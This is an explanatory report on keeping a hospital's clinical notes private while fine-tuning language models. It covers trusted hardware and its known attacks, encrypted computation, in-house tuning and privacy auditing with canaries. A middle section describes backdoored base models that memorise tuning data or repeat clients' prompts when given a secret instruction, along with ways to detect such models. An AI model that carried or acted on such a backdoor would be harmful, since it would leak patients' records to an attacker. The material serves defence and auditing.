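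Besides adding up updates, attested servers can run DP methods that keep information from earlier rounds, such as the DP-FTRL method behind Gboard's models. These methods usually give better accuracy than splitting the noise among the phones. Attested servers can also train models too large to send to a phone, but the phones then upload encrypted examples instead of updates, so a failure of the TEE could expose the messages themselves.

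Google first used the system for counting, not for training language models. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Google Research, March 2025) announced it as a way to find words that Gboard didn't yet know, and InfoQ (2025) reported that it covered more than 900 languages. Google Research says the underlying framework also works for machine learning.

Eichner and colleagues suggested combining trusted execution environments (TEEs) with cryptographic protocols, in case the hardware fails. The one-message protocol that Gascón and Raykova described is an example.

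### Trusting the chip maker and the software

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the companies that make the chips. A manufacturer that misused its signing keys, or a thief who stole them, could sign a report for an unprotected machine. With a confidential GPU, the hospital depends on two manufacturers, Nvidia and either Intel or AMD.

Outsiders can't fully check the hardware designs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of Nvidia's protected mode, says that Nvidia's proprietary components make security analysis difficult. It calls the mode a major step forward but reports that some of the metadata on messages between the main processor and the GPU isn't encrypted.

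An operator may learn something from how a sealed program behaves, such as how long its operations take or which parts of memory it uses. Security researchers call these clues side channels. AMD's *SNPeek* responds to a toolkit that measures such leaks on AMD's confidential virtual machines. AMD considers the techniques known and outside the protection it promises, though it has added some defences to its newest processors. For the hospital, the most obvious clue is probably the length of each note, which the program can hide by padding the notes or packing them into blocks of equal size.

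A genuine attestation report proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A training program might write sample notes to an ordinary log file when it hits an error, or save a checkpoint without encrypting it. Attestation would still succeed because the hospital approved the faulty program. Training software also relies on large libraries that change often, and someone must approve a new hash after every update. A small program with few features is easier to inspect, and the hospital can also block all network connections except its own.

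Flaws in the chip can defeat attestation without physical access to the machine. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's technology. It gave a malicious cloud host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory and could also forge attestation reports. The researchers said it worked every time. A client planning to rent AMD machines should ask the provider how it has dealt with this flaw, and should refuse reports from machines with outdated firmware.

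### Physical attacks: Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could break TEEs with cheap equipment. Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, extracted sensitive information from protected servers using a custom-built module that cost less than €50.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked newer servers with DDR5 memory. For less than $1,000, they built a device, mostly from second-hand parts, that records the encrypted data passing between the processor and its memory. Intel's and AMD's server chips always encrypt the same value at the same memory location in the same way. By matching the repeated patterns, the team recovered a secret key that Intel processors use for attestation. The machine they took it from was rated as fully up to date by Intel's system.

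With that key, the team could sign reports for software running outside any TEE. It also presented an Nvidia GPU attestation from another computer as its own, and ran GPU jobs with no protection while the checks succeeded. If the hospital's provider did this, it would receive the decryption key in step 5 and could read every note.

The manufacturers don't plan to fix this. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), the latter a response to the team behind Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory. The affected chips include Intel's Xeon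 6 family, which Asad and Grunseid used in their speed tests.

These answers depend on the data centre's operator keeping attackers away from the machines. But the hospital wants a TEE partly because it doesn't want to rely on the operator. At a large cloud company, an attacker would have to reach the right server and attach equipment to it unnoticed, which is much harder than copying a file. A TEE therefore gives good protection against remote intruders and curious administrators, but much less against a provider willing to tamper with its own servers.

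After TEE.fail, some services began to verify that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. The hospital can ask for the same checks. It should be most cautious about small providers that rent out hardware in places nobody has inspected, because a valid report from such a place may prove very little.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets the provider compute on data the client has encrypted, without decrypting it or relying on protected hardware. Only the client can decrypt the result.

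A toy version shows how this is possible. The hospital's secret key is 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 10,000. To encrypt 3, the hospital multiplies it by 100, picks a random number, say 25, and adds 25 × 7 and a small random error, say 2. That makes 300 + 175 + 2 = 477, so it sends the pair (25, 477). In the same way, 4 might become (61, 826), with an error of −1.

The provider can add the two pairs to get (86, 1303). To decrypt this, the hospital calculates 1303 − 86 × 7 = 701, then divides by 100 and rounds to get 7, the sum of 3 and 4. The provider can also multiply the first pair by a model weight of 5 to get (125, 2385). The hospital then calculates 2385 − 125 × 7 = 1510, and dividing by 100 and rounding gives 15, the product of 3 and 5.

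A layer of a language model consists mostly of such multiplications and additions. Anyone could guess a key of 7, but real schemes use keys made of a thousand numbers or more. The errors make those schemes secure, but the errors grow with each operation. In the example, multiplying by 5 raised the error from 2 to 10, and an error above 50 would give a wrong answer. Multiplying two encrypted numbers makes the error grow much faster. The provider must then refresh the numbers through a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

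*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) avoids bootstrapping by giving part of the work to the client. The provider multiplies encrypted numbers by the public weights of an open-weight model. The client decrypts the result, adds its LoRA adapter's output, does the steps that are hard to compute on encrypted data, and re-encrypts the numbers for the next layer. The provider never receives the adapter, but the client has to stay connected throughout.

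With Llama-3.2-1B on a laptop GPU, one training step on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds, or 216 seconds per token. If a chart and its note have 1,000 tokens, the hospital's file has 50 million tokens, and one pass through it at that speed would take about 340 years. A thousand such GPUs would need four months.

The method should reduce the model's quality only slightly. It requires rounding the model's numbers to 8 bits, and in an unencrypted test on mathematics problems, the best way of rounding left the model's perplexity almost unchanged (1.239 compared with 1.238). The encrypted run closely followed the unencrypted one, but Frery and colleagues compared only the first five steps.

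*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the provider do nearly everything, so the client can disconnect during training. It builds on *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024), which replaced one of the hardest operations in the model with a simpler function. The model in *FELID* was tiny, with two layers containing about 14 million weights. Processing one batch of 16 texts, each up to 128 tokens long, took 651 seconds on an H200, a powerful data-centre GPU. This was eight times as fast as the 2024 design on the same hardware. Bootstrapping took 407 of the 651 seconds.

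Five passes through MRPC, a standard set of 3,668 sentence pairs, would still take almost nine days at that speed. On three language tasks, the average score was 0.746 with encryption and 0.750 without. The average for a second version of the model fell more, from 0.755 to 0.736.

### Splitting the numbers between parties

In secure multiparty computation, the client splits each number into random-looking shares and gives them to different parties. For example, 5 could become 62 and 43, which add up to 105, or 5 modulo 100. Neither share alone reveals anything about the number, but two parties that combine their shares can recover it. If the hospital splits its notes between two cloud companies, the notes stay private only if the companies never collude.

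Each party can add shares by itself, but multiplication requires help. Suppose the parties hold shares of x = 5 and y = 3. A dealer gives them shares of two random numbers, a = 12 and b = 40, and of their product, c = 480. The parties reveal x − a = −7 and y − b = −37 to each other, which is safe because a and b are random and secret. They can then compute shares of the product from

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

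Here that is 480 − 280 − 444 + 259 = 15. Every multiplication of two secret numbers needs a new set of a, b and c and another exchange of messages. Other functions in the model need many such exchanges, so network traffic soon becomes the main bottleneck.

In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this method to tune RoBERTa-large, an older model with about 355 million parameters that is suited to classifying text. They trained a small LoRA adapter on the last eight of the model's 24 layers, with the client and the provider each using one A100 GPU. Training it to judge film reviews from 32 short examples took 150 steps and 2.5 hours on a fast local network, and moved 3.9 terabytes per party. On a slower connection, like the one a hospital might have to a distant data centre, the job took 27.7 hours. The tuned model was 86.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% after ordinary training.

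Longer texts require more time and data transfer. Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, averaging 100 tokens, took 11.8 hours and 20.5 terabytes of data transfer, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.3%. At that rate, one pass through the hospital's 50 million tokens would take seven weeks and move about 2 petabytes, and the resulting model would not be able to write a discharge note.

These figures leave out the dealer's work, which adds about a quarter to the traffic. The dealer must not collude with either party, so the hospital would have to find a third organisation that it trusts. The method also assumes that both parties follow the protocol, and it reveals the length of each example.

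This table compares the approaches with ordinary training. The slowdowns for the encrypted methods are rough estimates based on how many operations the same step takes without encryption.

| Approach | Model | Measured time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE (Asad and Grunseid) | 41 to 43 billion parameters | 2.4 to 18 s per step | 1.1 to 1.24 times |
| Multiparty computation (Xie and colleagues) | 355 million parameters | 60 s per step of 32 short texts | About 600 times |
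| Homomorphic, with the client's help (Frery and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 58 min per step of 16 tokens | About 35,000 times |
| Homomorphic, provider only (Zhang and colleagues) | Two layers | 11 min per batch of 16 texts | More than 65,000 times |

A TEE is the only one of these methods that the hospital could practically use now. Encrypted computation might suit a client with a few dozen short examples and a simple classification task, but that client could probably tune the small model it needs on its own computer.

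### What the finished model still reveals

None of these methods limits what the finished model reveals to its users. They aim to produce the same adapter as ordinary training, so the model can repeat a patient's phone number from its training data just as easily.

The provider may be able to attack the adapter too if it receives a readable copy. In the TEE job and in Frery and colleagues' method, only the hospital gets one. In *VeilTune*, the provider gets one because the method treats the adapter as the provider's business secret. Xie and colleagues exclude attacks on the finished adapter from their guarantee, so a provider that never saw the notes might still extract parts of them from it.

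The hospital can combine hidden training with DP. If the approved program in a TEE runs DP-SGD, the attestation is strong evidence that the provider added the noise, because it shows that the processor loaded that program. With Frery and colleagues' method, the hospital updates the adapter on its own machine, so it could clip the gradients and add the noise itself.

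## Tuning an open-weight model in-house

A hospital can download an open-weight model and tune it on its own machines, instead of relying on protected hardware or encryption to keep a provider from reading its notes. No provider then receives the notes, or the charts that clinicians enter later. The tuned model can still repeat patients' details to its users, so the hospital needs a protection such as differential privacy (DP). The hospital also takes over the provider's other jobs, including securing the servers.

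### Who sees the data in each method

*Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) compares private methods for adapting open and closed models. All seven use differential privacy to limit what the model's users can learn about the client's records. They differ in what information reaches the company that hosts the model.

The four methods for closed models don't change any weights. They put private examples, or text derived from them, into the prompt.

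| Method | Model | How it works | Host sees training records | Host sees queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-ICL | Closed | About 100 prompts, each with different records, take a noisy vote on every answer | Yes | Yes |
| PromptPATE | Closed | About 200 such prompts vote on labels for public examples, and the best few examples go into one prompt | Yes | Yes |
| DP-FewShotGen | Closed | Prompts with private records write new examples word by word, with noise | Yes, unless a local open model writes them | Yes |
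| DP-OPT | Closed | A local open model writes the prompt with DP, and the client sends only that | Only what the prompt reveals | Yes |
| PromptDPSGD | Open | DP-SGD trains a short series of numbers placed before each input | No | No |
| PrivateLoRA | Open | DP-SGD trains a LoRA adapter | No | No |
| DP-FineTune | Open | DP-SGD trains all the weights | No | No |

DP-OPT protects the records best among the closed-model methods, though at a high ε its prompts may still contain text close to the private examples. It also needs a capable open model on the client's own machines. Hanke and colleagues point out that a client with such a model could tune it directly without ever contacting the host.

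### Accuracy and cost in the 2024 comparison

Llama 3 8B with DP LoRA classified sentences as positive or negative with 96.0% accuracy at ε = 8, while GPT-4 Turbo with DP-ICL was 95.9% accurate. Ten thousand queries cost $0.78 with Llama and $138 with GPT-4 Turbo. Training Llama cost another $27.60, so Llama became cheaper overall after about 2,000 queries.

Most of that price gap comes from DP-ICL's 100 prompts per query. With a single prompt per query, 10,000 queries to GPT-4 Turbo would have cost about $1.38. The test was also easy. GPT-3 Davinci, an older closed model, was 92.4% accurate without any private examples, so tuning could improve accuracy only a little.

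The other classification tasks separate the methods more clearly:

| Task | Best closed model with DP prompting | Llama 3 8B with DP LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment (SST2) | 95.9% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 96.0% |
| Judging sentiment (MPQA) | 92.1% (Claude 2.1) | 87.3% |
| Sorting questions into six types | 79.3% (Claude 2.1) | 96.8% |
| Spotting sentences about disasters | 78.9% (GPT-3 Davinci) | 80.8% |

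Claude's scores came with a much stronger privacy guarantee, since PromptPATE used an ε below 0.3. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 16.2% on the question types. OpenAI's interface returned just 20 candidate tokens per answer, and the right label might not have been among them. A client using a closed model can work only with what the host chooses to expose.

Summarising conversations is closer to drafting a discharge note. On that task, GPT-4 Turbo with DP-ICL had a ROUGE-L score of 33.4 out of 100 and cost $3,419 for 10,000 queries. Vicuna 7B, an open model, scored 40.2 with DP LoRA and cost $17.47 including training. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording matches reference summaries, which tuning teaches directly, so the scores may exaggerate how much more useful the tuned model's summaries were.

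Hanke and colleagues conclude that open models are strictly preferable for private work. Their evidence supports this conclusion for privacy from the host, but less firmly for quality. They prompted the closed models and tuned the open ones, and both models and prices have changed since 2024. They also set δ to one divided by the number of examples, which is looser than usual, and protected individual examples rather than people.

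The newer *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* doesn't compare open models with closed ones, because closed models' interfaces don't offer training with DP or detailed token probabilities, and their developers don't disclose the training data. Sha and colleagues add that clients often can't tune the newest closed models at all. The hospital must therefore choose between a tuned open model and a stronger closed model with a good prompt, and it will have to compare their drafts itself.

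### How far open models trail closed ones

In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on one general measure, an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was about six months behind.

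The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may better indicate how a model will handle a hospital's charts, because developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen.

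Open models can also be cheaper to query. In October, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On a different Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. But a hospital would have to send its charts to Moonshot to get Moonshot's price.

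Few hospitals could run such a model themselves. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Shen reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). At four bits per weight, those parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory in a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors, and training would need more. The hospital would more likely tune a model with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, which would trail the closed models by more than these figures suggest. Whether that matters depends on the task. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models locally, reports that members found open models weaker in general but sometimes better in a niche.

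### What Thomson Reuters spent

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, built its own model from an open-weight one. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) draws on an interview with Joel Hron, the company's technology chief. The company first tried commercial models and simple LoRA tuning, which made the models better at the target tasks but worse at others. It then took a Qwen model, trained it further on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text, and tuned it in several stages.

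The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, about 1% of the roughly $40 million Hron estimated for the whole project. The project took about 30 scientists and engineers two years. The company also had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, and tests it could use to detect when the model got better at law but worse at something else. Even so, the model handles only 5% to 10% of the AI work in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, mostly reviewing large sets of contracts. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with some smaller ones, do the rest.

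The hospital's job is much smaller, since its file has about 50 million tokens, 1/4,000 as many as Thomson Reuters used. C3 AI, a business software company, is a closer match in staffing, since it credits a small data-science group with the work. It has tuned five generations of its model as stronger open models came out, which shows that tuning in-house is a continuing job. Both companies mainly wanted a model that knew their field, so their experience is more useful for estimating cost and effort than for judging privacy.

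### What it would cost the hospital

The hospital could tune an 8-billion-parameter model on one data-centre GPU. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for one pass through the file. A GPU that sustains 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, would finish a pass in about two hours. Three passes would take six hours and cost $18 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

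Training with DP costs more. In the closest case Hanke and colleagues tested, DP LoRA training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 85,000 questions about documents cost $293 at 2024 prices. At that rate, training on 50,000 notes would cost about $170, and ten trial runs would bring the total to about $1,900. In the same test, a 1-billion-parameter model with all its weights tuned cost $137 and scored higher than LoRA models with 6.9 billion and 13 billion parameters.

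Keeping the model available to clinicians costs far more than training it. These are round planning figures, which a hospital should replace with real quotations:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers with one GPU each, in case one fails | $40,000 each, replaced after four years | $20,000 |
| Electricity | 1 kilowatt per server at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $2,600 |
| Half of one engineer's time | $200,000 a year for a full-time post | $100,000 |

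Suppose the hospital drafts 50,000 notes a year, each using 700 tokens of chart as input and 300 tokens of output. At October's prices, that would cost $220 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and $440 with Claude Opus 5.5. Real charts are often longer, and some models write out their reasoning first, but even a bill ten times as large would be small compared with the engineer's salary.

Hanke and colleagues found that open models are cheaper, but they counted only computing time. Similarly, one forum member in *Open AI in the Wild* spent $20 on electricity to process 8 billion tokens at home, a job that would have cost $400 from the cheapest provider, but the $20 excludes hardware. In *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models* (2026), Morgan, whose company Ollama makes software for running these models, describes a client with heavy usage that cut its token costs by 30% after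 moving most engineering work to open models. A hospital that drafts 50,000 notes a year would be paying extra for privacy, unless it already has suitable servers and staff.

The hospital could rent GPUs instead of buying them. At $3 an hour, one GPU running all year costs about $26,000. Renting would again put the data on another company's machines, which would hold the decrypted notes during training and the charts during use. The hospital would control the software and could delete the files itself, but an American hospital would still need a business associate agreement with the cloud company. To keep that company from reading the data, the hospital would need a trusted execution environment.

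### When the hospital guards the servers

The main objection to in-house tuning is that a hospital may protect its servers less well than a large cloud company does. The cloud company has a bigger security team, installs updates faster and controls who enters the building. A hospital's new GPU server may lack the protections that cover its record system, and several people may share the server's administrator password. If a thief can copy the training file from that server, withholding the file from a provider has done little to keep it private.

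The original notes stay in the hospital's record system whether it tunes a model in-house or uses a provider. Uploading a copy to a provider gives thieves a second target without removing the first. In-house tuning also creates new copies, including the exported file, the checkpoints and the adapter. The hospital needs to protect those copies at least as well as the original records. If it can't, a provider with strong security and a strict contract may be the safer choice.

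The hospital must also secure the software around the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a privacy guarantee for a model's weights isn't enough if prompt logs, caches or the documents the model searches remain exposed. A hosted service manages some of these. When the hospital runs the model itself, an engineer who turns on full logging to fix a bug could leave thousands of patient charts in a plain text file.

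All this takes people who understand both security and model training, and they are scarce. If the hospital has only one engineer working on this half-time, nobody may be able to update the model after that person leaves.

The keyboard maker, however, would have to collect messages from 100,000 phones to tune a model in-house, so users would have to trust the company with their messages.

### Base models built to leak tuning data

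Someone may have altered the weights of a downloaded base model so that it retains or reveals the data a client later trains it on. The weights can't send data anywhere by themselves, so the attacker also has to query the tuned model or obtain a copy of it.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built models in which some weights act as traps. When a suitable training example reaches a trap, the update writes that example into the trap's weights. The trap then closes so that later training doesn't overwrite it, and anyone who has the finished weights can read the example back. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of examples from small image and text models. They tested full fine-tuning for classification and left LoRA for later work.

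These traps also weaken the case for a loose DP guarantee. Models trained at ε = 8 often leak much less than the guarantee permits, which is why some organisations accept such a high value. But with a tampered base model, Feng and Tramèr brought the leakage close to the theoretical limit. A hospital that doesn't trust its base model therefore needs an ε small enough to protect patients on its own.

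In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) strengthened membership inference, an attack that tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. They chose target records and made a small language model memorise them before releasing it. Fine-tuning then reinforced the model's memory of the targets that were in the client's training data, while its memory of the others faded. On records from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital data, the attack's true positive rate rose from 2.4% to 93.3% at a 1% false positive rate. The attacker must already have the records, as with any membership inference.

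*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that extracts text the attacker has never seen, using only queries. Before releasing a model, the attacker trains it to repeat prompts from its training data when given a secret instruction. After a client tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the client's prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, each tuned on 5,000 examples. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the prompts word for word, or up to 94.9% if the attacker knew their opening words. The hospital's prompts are patients' charts. The tampering didn't noticeably lower the models' scores on general tests, and the attack also worked with LoRA.

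### Checks on a downloaded model

As in federated training, the hospital should get the model directly from its developer and verify the files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which the publisher signs the model and the client verifies the signature. The signature check catches changes made after signing, but it doesn't help if the developer tampered with the model.

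The hospital should also refuse to run code that comes with the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 45,000 model repositories that contain custom code. If a user turns on a setting that trusts such code, the code runs while the model loads and can do anything the user's own programs can, including copying files to an outsider. Loading weights from some older file formats can also run code, so the hospital should choose a format such as safetensors, which avoids this. Blocking the training machine's outgoing connections is a further safeguard.

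Computing the loss on answers only can block the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested. The attack depends on computing the loss on prompts too, which several popular training programs do by default. With the answers-only setting, the hospital's model doesn't learn to write the charts in the prompts. It still learns to write the notes in the answers, and the experiments don't show whether a similar attack could extract those. Differential privacy reduced the leakage but often lowered quality substantially. Training for more passes over the data could make the leakage worse.

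Looking for the backdoor directly is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues asked a tampered model for its training prompts in different words from the secret instruction. This recovered 26.7% of them, compared with 4.6% from a clean model, a large enough gap to raise suspicion. When the secret instruction was a nonsense phrase, the same test recovered only 6.2%, too close to the clean result to be much of a warning.

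Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes an automatic scanner that extracts memorised text from a model, picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether they change the model's behaviour in ways typical of a backdoor. It worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and raised few false alarms. But it works best on backdoors that always produce the same response, and a backdoor that leaks a client's data produces many different ones. A clean scan also wouldn't rule out the traps that Feng and Tramèr built, because they don't need a secret phrase.

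Since no check can prove that the weights are clean, the hospital should make the tuned model hard for outsiders to reach. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 responses for each of at least 50 opening words. If only clinicians can query the model and the hospital limits queries per account, an attack on that scale would be hard to carry out unnoticed. A public app has much less protection, and if the model runs on users' phones, an attacker can query it without limit and read its weights.

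## Testing the tuned model and deleting what is left

Before anyone outside the project team can query the tuned model, the client should attack it. The hospital's test would have five steps:

1. Before training, write canaries (invented records) and put a random half of them in the training file.
2. After training, give only the testers access, and try to extract details of the canaries and of some real patients.
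3. Run a membership test on all the canaries and convert the result into a lower bound on ε.
4. Compare the results with limits that the hospital set before training, and retrain if the model fails.
5. Release the model with access controls, and delete the copies that nobody needs.

### Designing the canaries

For the hospital, a canary should be an invented patient with a chart and notes in the usual format. A program draws the patient's phone number and record number at random, so the untuned model can't guess them. It then flips a coin for each invented patient to decide whether the notes go into the training file. The held-back half shows how often the attack succeeds by luck. Both halves must come from the same process. Otherwise, a test could tell them apart by style.

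To test a patient-level guarantee, the hospital should flip the coin once for each patient, not once for each note. The number of notes per canary should also vary. If 1,000 invented patients are split into four equal groups, with one, three, six or 12 notes per patient, including half of the patients in each group adds about 2,750 notes, or 5% of the enlarged file.

Varying the number of copies shows how repetition affects extraction. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a test with 800 email addresses and phone numbers that appeared between one and 50 times in the training file. Without DP, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4% of those that appeared five times and 64.4% of those that appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none at ten copies but 61.7% at 50. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, the share of the same 50 canaries that was extracted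 rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten. The safe number of copies can therefore differ between models.

The hospital also has to choose when to add the canaries. If it adds them before it removes identifiers and duplicates, it tests the whole process. If it adds them afterwards, it learns what the model would do with an identifier that the detector missed. It could run both tests, using a separate group of canaries for each.

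Writing a thousand invented patients by hand would take too long. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write their canaries. Their prompt described the kind of email they wanted, with realistic names and some unusual details, but contained no private data. They also raised the model's temperature, which makes it choose less likely words more often. Because the canaries are invented, testers can read and repeat them without exposing anyone.

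Mitchell and colleagues recommend putting canaries in the training run for the model the client will release, so that the test covers that exact model. But an invented patient may then turn up in a clinician's draft, and large numbers of very strange canaries made their model slightly worse. The hospital could instead train a second model with the same settings and test that one, which would roughly double the computing needed.

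### Why weak canaries give false comfort

A developer who plants canaries that the model doesn't easily memorise will find little leakage, even if the model has memorised real records. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on conversations and planted canaries that each ended in a one-token secret. At a 1% false positive rate, a membership test found 4.2% of the canaries when the secret was a random token and 49.6% when it was a new token that the model had not been trained on before.

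Stranger canaries aren't always better, though. With LoRA, Mitchell and colleagues found that strings of random tokens were often hard for the model to learn. The best sampling temperature for membership tests rose with the adapter's rank, from 0.8 to 1.0 at rank 4 to about 2 at rank 64. Extraction worked best on more ordinary text. In one experiment, they trained with far too little DP noise for a useful guarantee. Only the canaries written by the language model revealed a worrying leak, and the model would have seemed safe if tested with any of five older designs.

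The hospital should therefore use at least two kinds of canary. Realistic but invented patient records with random phone numbers show whether someone could extract a number from the model. Odder canaries, which can include new tokens if the hospital controls the training program, give a more sensitive test of whether a record was in the training data.

A client that uploads synthetic text can test it in a similar way. The client plants canaries in the private data, generates the synthetic text, trains another model on that text and tests the second model for traces of the canaries. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, this method was far more sensitive than counting pairs of neighbouring words, and it even allowed some extraction.

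### Running the attacks

To test for extraction, the testers enter the text that comes before each secret and check whether the model's answer contains the secret. They should do this for planted and held-back canaries, on the tuned and untuned models, first with greedy decoding and then with about ten random samples per prompt. They should also try to extract real patients' notes, using only the hospital's template and a name, because real notes may be easier to extract than invented ones.

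If the model reveals none of the 125 planted patients with six notes each, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true leak rate for such patients is below 2.4%. But a rate near that limit across all 8,000 real patients would still mean about 190 leaks.

The testers also need a membership test. A simple score is the log-probability the tuned model gives a canary minus the log-probability the base model gives it. Neither test can replace the other. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing*, one membership attack separated training records from others with an AUC above 0.96 on several models. But its AUC for identifying which training records someone could extract was only 0.544, barely better than guessing. The hospital therefore can't find its most exposed patients by checking only the notes with the highest membership scores.

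### From attack results to a lower bound on epsilon

Differential privacy limits an attack's true positive rate (TPR) to e^ε times its false positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Rearranging this gives the smallest ε that is consistent with a successful attack:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The attack by Ilić and colleagues on Llama-2 with LoRA found 17.6% of training passages at a 1% false positive rate. Ignoring δ and sampling error, this means ε is at least ln(17.6), or about 2.9, so a claim that the training procedure had an ε of 2 would be wrong. The model had no DP guarantee, so 2.9 is only a lower bound, not its actual ε.

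Allowing for sampling error lowers the figure, because the true TPR may be lower than the measured one and the true FPR higher. Ilić and colleagues tested 10,000 passages of each kind, so they had about 1,760 true positives and 100 false ones. If the passages are treated as independent, a cautious calculation at 95% confidence uses a TPR of 16.9% and an FPR of 1.22%, which gives an ε of at least 2.6. With only 500 passages of each kind and the same measured rates, there would be five false positives, the cautious rates would be about 14.4% and 2.3%, and the bound would drop to 1.8.

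The bound also depends on where the testers set the attack's threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same attack found 4.3% of training passages, which is 43 times the false positive rate and gives a bound of ln(43), or about 3.8. Testers who try many thresholds and report the best one will exaggerate the leak. They should choose the threshold on one set of canaries and measure the result on another.

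### Testing with one training run

The definition of DP compares models trained with and without one record, so the traditional test trains hundreds of models of each kind. Few clients could afford that. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed that many canaries in one run can replace many runs:

1. Flip a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training file.
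2. Train the model once.
3. Score every canary with a membership test.
4. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Before the test, each canary has even odds of being in the file. Evidence from an ε-DP model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so each guess has at most an e^ε/(e^ε + 1) probability of being right. If a fraction p of the guesses is right, the estimate of ε is ln(p/(1 − p)). Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses gives a valid lower bound on ε even when all the canaries share one training run.

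This table shows the results for 100 guesses, ignoring δ:

| Correct guesses | ε from the raw share | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 75 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | No limit | 3.5 |

Even a perfect score on 100 guesses can't show that ε is above 3.5. A hospital would need thousands of guesses to check a claim of ε = 8.

Panda and colleagues used this method with 1,000 canaries and 100 guesses on a small GPT-2 model that they had trained with LoRA at ε = 4. With new-token canaries, the lower bound on ε was 1.24 at 95% confidence and 1.01 at 99%. With random canaries, it was 0.13 at 95% and zero at 99%. In another set of runs, the bound rose from zero when the model saw each canary about once to 0.91 when it saw each about ten times.

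### What success and failure prove

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) gives two main goals for such tests: checking whether a guarantee holds in practice and estimating the actual leakage. A successful attack can show that the guarantee does not hold.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested published software that was supposed to guarantee ε = 0.21 for a model that reads handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models with one extra image and 100,000 without it. Their attack flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. Even with a generous allowance for chance, ε had to be above 2.79. A thousand models would have been enough to refute the guarantee with 99% confidence. A programming error had made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The developers accepted the finding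 and began fixing the error.

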